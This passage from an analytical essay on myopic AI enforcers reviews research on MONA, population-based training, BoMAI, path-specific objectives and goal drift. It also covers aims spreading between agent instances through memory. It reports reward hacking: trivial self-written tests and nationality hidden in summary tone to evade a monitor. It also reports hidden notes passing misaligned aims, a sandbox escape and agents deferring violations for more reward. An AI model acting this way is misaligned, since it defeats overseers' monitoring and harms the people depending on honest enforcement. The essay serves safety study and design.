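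They also define a *response incentive*, which an agent has for something in its surroundings if a change in that thing would change the agent's best decision. Designers want an enforcer to have a response incentive for its record but no control incentive over it. If the record shows 300 missing chips, the enforcer should act differently, but it should have no reason to make the record show that number.

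Farquhar and colleagues apply the test to MONA, their method of combining a myopic objective with an overseer's approval. By their Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent choosing an action has a control incentive over the state the action produces and over the reward and approval it receives for that action, but not over any later state or reward. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also has a control incentive over later states and rewards.

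In the proof's diagram of ordinary training, arrows lead from the action to the state it produces, from that state to every later state, and from each state to a reward that counts toward the objective. MONA leaves later rewards out of the objective, so no path through a later state ends in a reward that counts.

In this diagram, the enforcer's action today produces a note, the note affects its action next month, and that action affects next month's reward. The enforcer has a control incentive over the note if today's objective includes next month's reward, and otherwise has none. Notes from earlier episodes also have arrows leading into today's decision, but that decision can't change them, so reading any number of them creates no control incentive over them.

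The theorem has limits. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer who approves its actions. The theorem also describes an objective, and a trained network might have learned something else. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect optimisation can't rule out long-range schemes, because an agent may stumble into one whose first steps pay off immediately. For example, if reporting small violations took time the enforcer could use to score points elsewhere today, it would leave them unreported, and they would grow. The authors consider such accidents much less dangerous than an agent that searches for long-range schemes.

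### The same rewards with and without credit

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. The MONA agent and the ordinary agent received the same rewards, and differed only in whether training credited earlier steps with later rewards. In two of the settings, the first step produces text that the second step works from, so these are in effect small experiments on memory.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write tests that made its later work easier. Asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but much better on a separate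 set the researchers had held back.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that the right answer was always yes for Welsh applicants and no for English ones, while the applicant's finances predicted the right answer only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and that an otherwise identical English one had very little disposable income. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

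In the grid world with the camera, Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and the agent learned to stop.

These results support the idea that the deciding factor is how training assigns credit. Both models could leave a message for their next step, but only the one whose training credited the message with later reward learned to abuse it. However, the language-model tasks had only two steps, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison over dozens of inspections.

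### Approval that depends on outcomes

If later rewards never count, the enforcer needs another way to learn which notes are useful. MONA relies on an overseer, who judges in advance how helpful an action will be later. When Farquhar and colleagues tried to make that judgement more accurate by simulating what happens next, the long-range cheating returned.

The researchers used the loan task again, but this time they passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, one that no longer learned, and let it decide on the loan. The score for that decision replaced a model's rating as the approval for the summary. The model writing the summaries was still myopic and received no credit for its own later decisions. Yet it learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality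 on an application, the decisions changed too.

Freezing the decision-maker had removed any reason for the model to coordinate with its future self, but not its reason to steer the frozen copy. The same could happen to the enforcer with ten undeclared chips. Suppose its discount factor is zero, but its overseer sets the approval by simulating the next inspection with a frozen enforcer. Waiting earns a reward of 3 in the simulation, so the overseer gives waiting an approval of 3 today. Reporting earns only 1 point, so the enforcer waits.

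Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of setting the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer carried out the rest of the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast.
4. The overseer completes the task in a simulator, and the result sets the approval.
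5. The AI completes the task in a simulator, and the result sets the approval.
6. The AI completes the task in reality, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

The prediction market has no access to outcomes when it makes its forecast, but traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it. Similarly, if notes of a certain kind keep preceding large seizures, a human overseer of enforcers may start approving them without knowing why they work.

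*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the camera result and begins to map the range between the extremes by adding approval signals that are learned rather than fixed in advance. It repeats the warning that MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. This rules out basing an enforcer's feedback on the number of violations it eventually stops, even though that is what a government most wants to reward.

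### Agents that play against their own past

Later results can also shape an enforcer without entering its training at all, through the choice of which enforcers to keep. The classic evidence on this comes from the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues set up, in which an agent with a discount factor of zero plays against its own move from the previous round. It earns these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
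|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last round, defecting gains it half a point now and loses it a full point next round. An agent that discounts the next round by less than half would cooperate, while a myopic one should defect. The test is for short-sightedness, so defecting is the desired result.

Agents trained with plain policy gradients almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although each agent's own training still had a discount factor of zero, the agents often learned to cooperate when populations were large and replacement was frequent. A steady defector earns −½ per round and a steady cooperator earns 0, so the replacement step favours the cooperator, even if no agent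 receives credit for a later reward or knows that there will be one.

Agents trained with Q-learning sometimes failed even without any selection between them, mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This happens because Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action. An agent that tends to repeat itself usually defects after defecting, for a reward of −½, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. The averages make cooperation look about as good as defection, though cooperating earns half a point less in any given round.

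However, this failure occurred only when the researchers fixed the opening state as cooperation and gave each agent one invented memory of having defected after a defection and lost half a point. Without this setup, the Q-learning agents always learned to defect, so the result doesn't show that myopia commonly fails under Q-learning. The evidence on population-based training is more worrying for enforcers, because developers routinely keep the systems that perform best.

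### Moving agents around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs one copy of the environment per agent and moves each agent to a different copy at every step. An agent that cooperates then benefits the next agent to arrive rather than itself, so it no longer looks better than its rivals. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of plain myopic training, although a small population with replacement after every round still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning agents settled on cooperation.

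Context swapping did not work in a more realistic test, a simulated news recommender that predicted which articles users would click on. Showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The system could therefore improve its accuracy by making its users more predictable. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the opportunity. Context swapping had no significant effect on how much the users changed.

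Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated this test. Swapping slowed the change at first, because it slowed learning, but led to more change in the end. They give two reasons why the method is only a partial remedy. The agents eventually return to environments they have already influenced, so the incentive is weaker but still there. The environments also diverge over time, so an agent moves into one that no longer resembles the one it left.

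### An enforcer renewed on its record

*Outer-loop selection* means choosing which trained systems to keep, copy or renew based on their results over many episodes. A government does this if it trains enforcers with a discount factor of zero but renews whichever version got the best results over the year.

Suppose every site develops one new violation a month. An enforcer that reports each one immediately earns 12 points a year. A patient enforcer leaves each violation for a month and then reports it for 3 points, which earns it 33 in its first year, since it has nothing to report in the first month. If one version in ten happens to be patient, a single renewal based on total points could replace all the others with copies of it. Monthly training works against this by rewarding immediate reports, and Carlsmith may be right that yearly selection usually has the weaker effect. But selection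 gets stronger if the government compares thousands of versions every week, which is easy to do in simulation.

Rotating the enforcers between sites would help in this example, because a prompt enforcer would then earn more than a patient one whether the other enforcers were patient or prompt. Among patient enforcers, a prompt one would report both the violation its predecessor left and the new one, earning 4 points a month while the others earned 3. Among prompt enforcers, a patient one would find no violation left by its predecessor and would earn 0 points while the others earned 1.

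Rotation works only if the government compares enforcers that share the same sites. If it runs a whole fleet of one version this year and a whole fleet of another next year, the patient fleet still earns far more in total, because its members are rewarded for violations that other members let build. Real sites also differ, as the recommender's environments did, so an enforcer might learn to let violations build only where it expects to return.

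A more direct remedy is to stop using results that waiting can improve to decide which enforcers to renew. The government could compare versions on single inspections with violations it had planted, or value each violation at the size it had when an enforcer could first have seen it. The same restriction has to apply to the people who train the enforcers. A team that adjusts its training settings until the yearly seizure figures improve is running an outer loop by hand, even if every setting it tries has a discount factor of zero.

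### A boxed agent that remembers everything

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, a boxed myopic agent that learns from its whole past but has no reason to plan beyond the present episode. In a sealed room, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and an operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

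The operator can then act on BoMAI's advice in the outside world. The results may come back into the room in a later episode, and BoMAI will learn from them, but by then the rewards it was trying to maximise are fixed.

BoMAI doesn't have to value future knowledge to explore, either, because its exploration comes from a rule outside its objective. In some episodes a human mentor chooses all the actions, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from those actions. The language agents that Jiang and colleagues trained, by contrast, explore because later rewards count.

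"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" describes a gap that remains even with the box. Once an episode is over, its rewards exist as numbers in a computer. BoMAI might believe that its true reward is the number the operator typed, or whatever number the computer ends up storing. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, both theories fit all of BoMAI's experience equally well. But the second belief would give it a reason to trick the operator into tampering with the computer after the door opens.

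More memory can't resolve this, so Cohen and colleagues bias BoMAI towards theories that need little computer memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes more. They prove that a strong enough bias can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless theories as close to one as they like. Their evidence for the assumption is thin. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

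An enforcer must work outside such a box, so it can gain from interfering with the world during an episode. If officials score an inspection at the end of the day, an enforcer that controls communications could spend the day blocking the company's complaints. Myopia removes its reasons to influence tomorrow's reward, and the box would also remove its reasons to influence anything outside the room today. A shorter episode gives it less time to interfere but doesn't protect against interference as the box would.

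An enforcer that only makes rulings could come closer, because it could run on a sealed computer while reviewers scored each ruling before anyone acted on it. But the score would measure how convincing the ruling was, not whether the hidden chips existed. Cohen and colleagues admit the same problem in BoMAI, which gains from being correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct answer.

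They also consider whether BoMAI might threaten the operator with harm in the outside world unless it gets a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can act there only through the operator, who can leave the room and do nothing. That answer is weaker for an enforcer, since doing nothing about a ruling might let a real violation continue.

### Using the record without a reason to change it

A discount factor of zero discards every later reward, including those that come from harmless planning. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest a more selective approach. They call part of an agent's surroundings *delicate* if, like a person's political beliefs, it is easy to harm by deliberately steering it and hard to say what state it should be in. A *path-specific objective* rewards an action for everything it achieves except what it achieves by changing the delicate part.

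Training scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action. In the authors' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective is scored as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

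The enforcer with ten undeclared chips can be treated the same way, with the size of the violation as the delicate part. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the default action is to report, training scores either choice as if the violation were gone by the next inspection, so reporting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. If the default is to do nothing, training scores either choice as if the next inspection will contain a violation worth 2.7 today, so reporting is worth 3.7 and waiting is worth 2.7. Reporting is worth 1 more than waiting in both cases, whatever the discount factor. If a storm cancels an inspection and the violation grows anyway, the enforcer will still report it.

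Designers could also treat the record as delicate. Training would score each action as if the notes had not changed, so it would not reward the enforcer for writing notes that benefit it later. The enforcer would still read the real notes at the next inspection and act on them, so it would have a response incentive without a control incentive. As with a discount factor of zero, though, it would have no reason to write good notes, so their quality would have to come from a registry's fixed rules or an overseer's approval.

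The method is hard to apply because the designers have to know what would have happened after the default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments alone can't reveal this beyond a single step, so the designers need a good simulator or further assumptions. A cruder substitute, keeping the delicate part fixed at its starting state, would be easy to apply to a file of notes.

Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent accidents. In the news recommender, path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, but the interests kept changing. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because people became more interested in whatever they saw. The method therefore requires the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Notes that an AI keeps rewriting probably fail this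 test. When GPT-5.4 updated its own lessons after each puzzle, the lessons got worse even though it wasn't rewarded for making them worse. A registry that only adds dated entries is more stable, because a careless entry leaves the earlier ones intact.

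## How goals can pass between episodes through memory

A government could avoid every training mistake described so far and still have an enforcer that plans ahead. The enforcer's weights may stay fixed once it starts work, but it updates its notes at every inspection. If it writes down an aim during one inspection and adopts that aim in later ones, it will pursue a long-range goal across inspections that nobody trained into it.

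Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls this *memetic spread*, after "meme", an idea that people copy from one another. Mallen worries that an AI could leave training well behaved, or nearly so, and then become consistently deceptive because of what its instances write to each other. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, such as the copy that carries out a single inspection.

### From one note to a lasting aim

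Memetic spread takes four steps:

1. One instance forms an aim that reaches beyond its own episode.
2. It can't achieve the aim before the episode ends, so it writes something that favours it.
3. Later instances read the note, and some of them adopt the aim.
4. Those instances now have a reason to repeat and protect the note. Aims that give no such reason gradually disappear from the memory.

In Mallen's example, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually reacts in a short-sighted way, such as replacing the filler text it has to process with something more pleasant. But occasionally it writes a note, in a form humans can't read, to make later instances care more about AI welfare. It hides the note's meaning because it expects the developer to object to the cost. The concern could eventually grow strong enough to motivate poisoning the next model's training data.

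A myopic enforcer seems unlikely to form such an aim, since it cares about nothing beyond its episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also by Mallen, suggests ways it still might. A *fitness-seeker* is an AI that mainly wants to perform well in training and evaluations, and an enforcer that cares only about its score for the current inspection would be one. It might pick up a larger aim by chance, or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, such as ending chip smuggling in a region instead of counting the chips in one building. It might hide a mistake and then have to hide the cover-up. Or it might notice that nobody is scoring it any more, become unsure what "a high score" means, and start to reflect on what it wants.

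The aim may need to arise only once. Suppose an instance writes such a note in one inspection in 10,000, and all instances share a memory. At 1,000 inspections a month, the chance of at least one such note within a year is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 70 percent.

A small advantage in persistence then compounds. Suppose the enforcer tidies its notes every month, and an ordinary note has a 90 percent chance of surviving each time. After two years, about 8 percent of ordinary notes are left. If a note gives its readers a reason to keep it that raises its monthly chance to 99 percent, its chance of lasting two years is about 79 percent.

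Developers would struggle to catch this in tests before deployment. They could build an artificial memory as large as a year's notes, but no long chain of instances would have read it, rewritten it and chosen what to keep. In 2025, Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" because there were no clear examples. A year later, Mallen pointed to the period when the chatbot Grok often referred to itself as "Mecha-Hitler" on X, though that was a character trait spreading between instances rather than a long-range plan.

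### How long the enforcer thinks its episode is

Memory could also make an enforcer plan ahead without giving it a new aim. An enforcer whose aim is a high score "in this episode" needs some idea of when the episode ends, and its notes could change that idea.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, whether or not they belong to the same conversation. An AI that receives its reward after one small job has little time to do anything drastic, but seizing power becomes a much more plausible way to score well if the AI regards its whole deployment as a single episode. An enforcer that starts each inspection by reading years of notes in its own style, along with a running count of the violations "we" have found, might well conclude that all its inspections belong to one very long episode.

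Redwood Research suggests that developers split a large task among many sub-agents, each with a narrow objective, and compares the loss of efficiency to bureaucracy. An enforcer could receive the task "check the March deliveries" instead of "prevent diversion". But then no instance would be responsible for noticing that the deliveries have been slightly short since 2027.

Continuing to train the enforcer while it works limits how far its behaviour can drift. It also gives a score-seeking enforcer a clear score to seek, and so less reason to reflect. But if the training signal estimates how much each action contributes to the success of the whole deployment, the enforcer may come to treat the whole deployment as its episode, which would give its instances a reason to work together.

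### Would patient notes win?

A critic who replied to Mallen's 2025 post raised a serious objection to the claim that persistent aims outlast the others. The critic argued that which aims last depends on the timescale over which memories are selected, not on whether something remains between episodes. Judging a note by how much it helps with six-month projects takes six months, which leaves few rounds of selection. Notes that help quickly go through many rounds in the same time and should outcompete those whose benefits take longer to appear.

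For example, suppose the enforcer's notes compete for space every week, and notes that help with that week's inspections become 10 percent more common each time relative to notes that help only after six months. If both kinds start out equally common, the first will be about 12 times as common after 26 weeks, because 1.1²⁶ ≈ 11.9. The second kind would have to be extremely useful at six months to catch up.

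The critic also thought that training and deployment select for similar things. If the much stronger selection in training hasn't produced a power-seeking AI, the weaker selection among text notes probably won't either. In the near term, the critic expected notes that spread sloppy work or ways of gaming a score, since training already produces those faults.

Mallen agreed that good behaviour in training lowers the risk, but not enough to make it the smaller of the two risks. Mallen mostly expects the dangerous aim to come from an ambitious task or from reflection, not from the blind selection of notes. Work in deployment, unlike in training, also isn't deleted when the episode ends. Future instances can continue or spoil a real project, so an instance in the middle of one has a natural reason to consider influencing them. Almost nothing an instance does in a training exercise affects the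 world afterwards. Another participant added that many copies learning separately for months would vary, so one might turn out misaligned and then affect the rest.

The critic accepted that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment, but still doubted that a text note could turn a current model into a schemer, even if someone searched hard for such a note. Notes in some other form might be worse.

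Much of this disagreement is about whether notes spread by selection or because an instance spreads them deliberately. The critic's argument works well for selection, and enforcement agencies can use it by judging notes on how they help with this month's inspections. It works less well for deliberate spreading, since an instance trying to influence its successors can write a persuasive note without hundreds of rounds of selection.

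### An aim left for a later session

In the most direct experiment, published in October 2026 as *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues tested 11 models in 20 scenarios with two sessions each. In the first session, they gave an instance a misaligned aim but no means of achieving it. In the second, they gave another instance the means, the first instance's notes, ordinary instructions and an unrelated task. They counted a success only if the first instance wrote the aim down and the second carried it out.

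This happened in 58 percent of runs when the first instance's instructions stated the aim. It happened in 18 percent when the instructions described only what the instance valued, without telling it to do anything misaligned or to write anything down. With values alone, the rate varied widely between models and was 4 percent for Mistral Medium and 62 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never happened without the misaligned instructions.

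The experiment is strong evidence that notes can pass an aim from one instance to another, but not that such an aim will arise on its own. Das and colleagues supplied the aim and searched for instructions that produced the behaviour, so their percentages show that it can happen, not how often it would. The result weakens the critic's doubt about text notes, because ordinary models often followed them. But each model carried out only a single action, which is much less than becoming a schemer. In about a third of replays where the opportunity was missing or unsuitable, the second instance tried to act anyway. That looks more like following an instruction than patiently pursuing a goal, although successful instances hid the action from the user about half the time.

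The researchers also put up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two. In five of the eight cases where those sessions added a lot of notes, the original note remained almost as effective at the end. It failed in the other three, which had the most harmful aims. In one of them, an instance in the 11th session recognised the note as hostile and added a warning for later instances. Memory can therefore pass on corrections as well as bad aims. The unrelated sessions could add notes but not delete any, so the aim never had to compete for space, and the experiment doesn't test whether persistent aims outlast others.

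Das and colleagues also describe a July 2026 incident outside their experiment, in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to their tasks. The agents used an internal software registry as a message board, where runs left notes that later runs read and built on. Passing a test isn't a long-range aim, but a strictly myopic agent would have gained nothing by helping a later run.

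### Changed behaviour without a long-range aim

Memory can also make an AI behave worse even when no person or AI is trying to pass on a goal. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of ordinary programming problems three times and write down the strategies it learned. When the agent could see these notes, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

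In another of their tests, the memory held records of past cases and the feedback on them. Leading models often copied whatever had received good feedback, even when that went against the interests of the people they served. A customer-service agent, for example, learned to offer refunds nobody had asked for. An enforcer could go wrong in the same way if companies complained about findings and praised inspectors who found nothing.

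The damage may not reverse on its own. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracked agents with memories only from harmless tasks in a simulated household. Harmful requests soon succeeded more often, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

The agents in these two studies became more compliant or more attached to old habits, but neither study found that they had begun to care about the future. The same is true of research on *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) studied stock-trading agents and found that drift came mainly from the agents continuing their earlier pattern of behaviour, and less from the amount of text since the goal was stated.

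*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models. An agent had to maximise profit for a fictional fund while receiving messages that urged it to cut emissions instead. Almost all the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had drifted from the goal over 30 steps of trading. Several continued the drift, including some that named the right goal but still didn't return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the trading tests.

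An agent can also inherit drift from its own earlier behavior. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed their instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but a version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting switched to the new goal. Similarly, if a treaty lowers a limit, an enforcer instance that has just read five years of rulings under the old limit might keep applying it.

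New facts can also change what a goal covers. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* gives the example of an AI that wants to help people and stores the conclusion that some animals or AIs count as people. The wording of its goal stays the same, but it acts differently. After a hard case, an enforcer of a ban on secret AI development might similarly record that a company which merely sells cooling equipment to a violator is "developing AI". Every later instance would then enforce a wider ban than the one governments signed, even if the enforcer remained perfectly myopic.

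### Deals between instances

Short-sighted instances might also cooperate with each other without sharing a long-range aim. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point and takes 10 from the next episode's agent. Each agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 points if they all press it and 0 if none do. So each would be 9 points better off under a deal in which it refrains if its predecessor did, even though it cares only about its own episode.

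The agents can't negotiate, but they may not have to if each treats its own decision as evidence of what its predecessor decided. Philosophers call this *superrationality*.

Enforcers could face the same choice. Suppose each inspection turns up one new violation, again worth 1 point if reported now or 3 points if reported at the next inspection. Each instance gets 1 point if they all report at once, but 3 if they all leave the new violation and report the one their predecessor left, which is bad for everyone else.

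A readable record of what predecessors did could strengthen such a deal, because an instance could check that the others had kept it. But the record could also break the deal. Once an instance reads that its predecessor left a violation at Site 14, those 3 points are available whatever it does next, so it can report both violations and get 4. Its own decision is no longer evidence about its predecessor's, because it already knows what its predecessor did. An instance that considers only the effects of its choice would therefore cheat. The deal survives if the instances follow whichever policy would have been best for all of them to adopt in advance, or if they continue the pattern in the record. The drift experiments suggest that language models could realistically do the second.

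A myopic agent can also act as if it cared about the future when it is unsure which episode it is in. Xu and Hubinger change the button so that pressing it takes 10 points from every agent after time step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has a probability p of being one of those later agents expects 1 − 10p points from pressing, so it refrains if p is above 10 percent. They also imagine two myopic players in a prisoner's dilemma whose moves have a 50 percent chance of being swapped. Each then does better by cooperating, because it might end up facing its own move.

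Memory may help keep an enforcer short-sighted. With a dated log, an instance can tell whether this is its first inspection or its thousandth, which it couldn't do if it had forgotten everything.

Xu and Hubinger consider building agents with a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, so that they would always defect against copies of themselves and never wonder which episode they were in. An agent that counts only what its choices cause comes close, but it would have a reason to make itself less dumb if it could. A commenter on their essay is more hopeful about current training, arguing that policy-gradient methods reward defection in such dilemmas, so agents trained in similar enough situations shouldn't collude unless developers also select whole agents by their results. The commenter adds that long-term values would probably still win if the agents reasoned for long enough.

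### Longer records and less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, in most cases, language models cooperated less in repeated games when they could see more of the history. The study had seven models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95 percent or higher in the other 10.

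The pattern is clearest in individual cases. In the public goods game, players choose whether to contribute to a shared pot.

| Past rounds visible | GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 47.4% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 36.2% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 13.1% | 16.7% | 100.0% |
| 80 | 4.0% | 20.6% | 100.0% |

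Remembering a single round made cooperation possible in all three cases. With long histories, cooperation broke down in two of them, because one defection led to retaliation and both stayed in memory for dozens of rounds.

Liu and colleagues also counted words in the models' written reasoning and found that, with longer histories, the models wrote less about the long-term benefits of cooperating. They wrote more about these benefits in the combinations where cooperation survived. When the researchers trained one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of this forward-looking reasoning, it cooperated more in all four games. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate in the trust game rose from 35 to 100 percent. The training examples came only from the public goods game, so the model had probably learned a general way of reasoning.

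In these games, players with a longer record focused more on the past and less on the future, which counts against the idea that more memory automatically produces more planning. This is limited evidence about enforcers, though. The researchers told the players to aim for long-term rewards, so the games did not test whether a myopic player stays myopic. The players also had no way to pass an aim to a later instance.

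The effect also depended on what the record contained. When Liu and colleagues replaced all but the last two rounds of an 80-round trust game history with invented rounds of cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially. Enforcers that read a long record of predecessors leaving violations for each other might likewise do the same, but they would probably report promptly if the record showed prompt reporting, so a few early instances could set the pattern for years.

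### What it costs to keep the memory clean

The obvious precaution is to read the notes, but this requires the enforcer to write in ordinary text, which may be less efficient than storing numbers that only the model can decode. Mallen warns that even text can carry hidden messages. A harmful note can also look innocent. When Das and colleagues had a language model screen each note before it entered the memory, the success rate fell from 48 to 14 percent where the aim was plainly harmful, but only from 68 to 40 percent where it was subtler. The subtler notes read like ordinary lessons or policies. A note such as "The manager of Site 14 cooperates best when visits are rare" would be hard to object to without knowing what happens at Site 14.

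Separate memories limit how far a bad note can spread. If a government divides 1,000 companies among 20 enforcers that can't read each other's notes, one bad note reaches about 5 percent of inspections. But if 20 of those companies are secretly working together, each enforcer will watch only one of them on average, and none is likely to see the connection. Someone would have to compare the enforcers' findings, and would need their own memory to do it.

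Regular resets limit how long a bad note can last. If one inspection in 10,000 produces such a note and the enforcer does 1,000 inspections a month, there is about a 10 percent chance that a bad note appears in any given month, and a monthly wipe removes it before the next. The reset has to cover everything the enforcer can write to. When Das and colleagues took away the memory tool, instances wrote the aim into ordinary files instead in 74 percent of sessions. Later instances had to find those files on their own, so the aim succeeded less often, in 11 percent of runs compared with 71 percent in the same cases with memory and no screening.

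If an external registry keeps the running totals, resetting an enforcer's memory does little harm to its search for known patterns but much more to its search for unknown ones. For example, an enforcer that clears its notes every December won't connect a technician's resignation in November with a crate that goes missing the following March, unless someone thought to record the resignation in the registry.

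Finally, an instance that hasn't read the notes can check the decisions of one that has. Mallen points out that since the AI was well behaved when it started work, developers can almost always go back to that version and ask it for help. They could also have it look through the notes for signs of a spreading aim, though it might be persuaded by what it read and not report it. But an enforcer that orders a search because of five small clues over three years would look arbitrary to a checker that doesn't read the notes.

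The checker could work with less context if the enforcer had to support each decision with dated entries from the registry. Clues that existed only in the enforcer's notes would then not count, so the enforcer would miss some violations. But the government could keep observations for as long as the slowest violation requires and delete the enforcer's advice to itself every month. The enforcer may need a power reading from three years ago to make a case, but it rarely needs advice that old on how to treat a site's manager.

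## Acting on a slow threat before it matures

An enforcer can detect a slow build-up and still have no reason to stop it, because stopping it means giving up points now to prevent harm that would come only later. Suppose the record shows that a company is assembling a secret data centre. Closing the site takes time that the enforcer could use to score 1 point elsewhere today. If nobody closes the site, the company will finish a dangerous AI in 20 episodes and do 100 points of harm.

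Seen from today, that harm counts for 100 × γ²⁰, where γ is the enforcer's discount factor. If this is the enforcer's only chance to act, closing the site is worthwhile when

100 × γ²⁰ > 1, which means γ > 0.01^(1/20) ≈ 0.79

The enforcer closes the site when γ is 0.9, because the discounted harm is 12.2 points. It leaves the site alone when γ is 0.7, because the discounted harm is then less than a tenth of a point. A fully myopic enforcer, with γ at zero, never closes it.

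Most enforcers would have more than one chance to close the site. If the penalty for closing it were always 1 point, any enforcer with γ below 1 would wait until the last chance, because a penalty counts for less the later it comes. But a large operation is usually harder to close than a small one. The table uses an assumed increase of 20 percent per episode, which brings the penalty to 32 points at the last chance, 19 episodes from now.

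| Discount factor | If the enforcer must decide now | If the enforcer can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Closes the site | Closes it at once, for 1 point |
| 0.8 | Closes the site | Closes it at the last opportunity, for 32 points |
| 0.5 | Leaves it open | Closes it at the last opportunity, for 32 points |
| 0.3 | Leaves it open | Never closes it |
| 0 | Leaves it open | Never closes it |

Partial myopia is therefore also risky. An enforcer with γ = 0.5 does act, but so late that a company finishing one episode earlier would escape.

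More memory can help only if the enforcer already gives some weight to the future. A better record can make it more certain that the harm is coming, which lowers the γ it needs to act at once. An enforcer that saw a one-in-ten chance of harm would need γ above 0.89, while one that was certain would need γ above 0.79. If γ is zero, more evidence makes no difference, and the designers have to give the enforcer an immediate reason to act.

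### A rule against the early step

A short-sighted enforcer can be led to act on a slow threat early by making the early step itself a breach. The proposed limit of 16 H100s per unregistered cluster does this. A few chips over the limit harm nobody, but closing the site is a correct enforcement action as soon as the enforcer finds them. If it gains 2 points for a correct closure and loses 1 point for carrying it out, it acts even when γ is zero and future rewards have no weight.

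AI companies already train models in a similar way. Carlsmith notes that a lab training a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. The lab can score that refusal immediately. But Carlsmith takes the example as a sign that developers want their models to care about the distant future, and an enforcer trained this way might learn to care about the purpose of a rule as well as the rule itself.

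The people who write the rule have to foresee which steps lead to harm, and a violator who plans for years can read the rule before taking the first step. Suppose the company needs 20 months to build its data centre by a route the rule doesn't cover, and governments need 24 months to notice the loophole and agree on an amendment. The company will finish before the amendment is agreed, even if the enforcer makes no mistakes.

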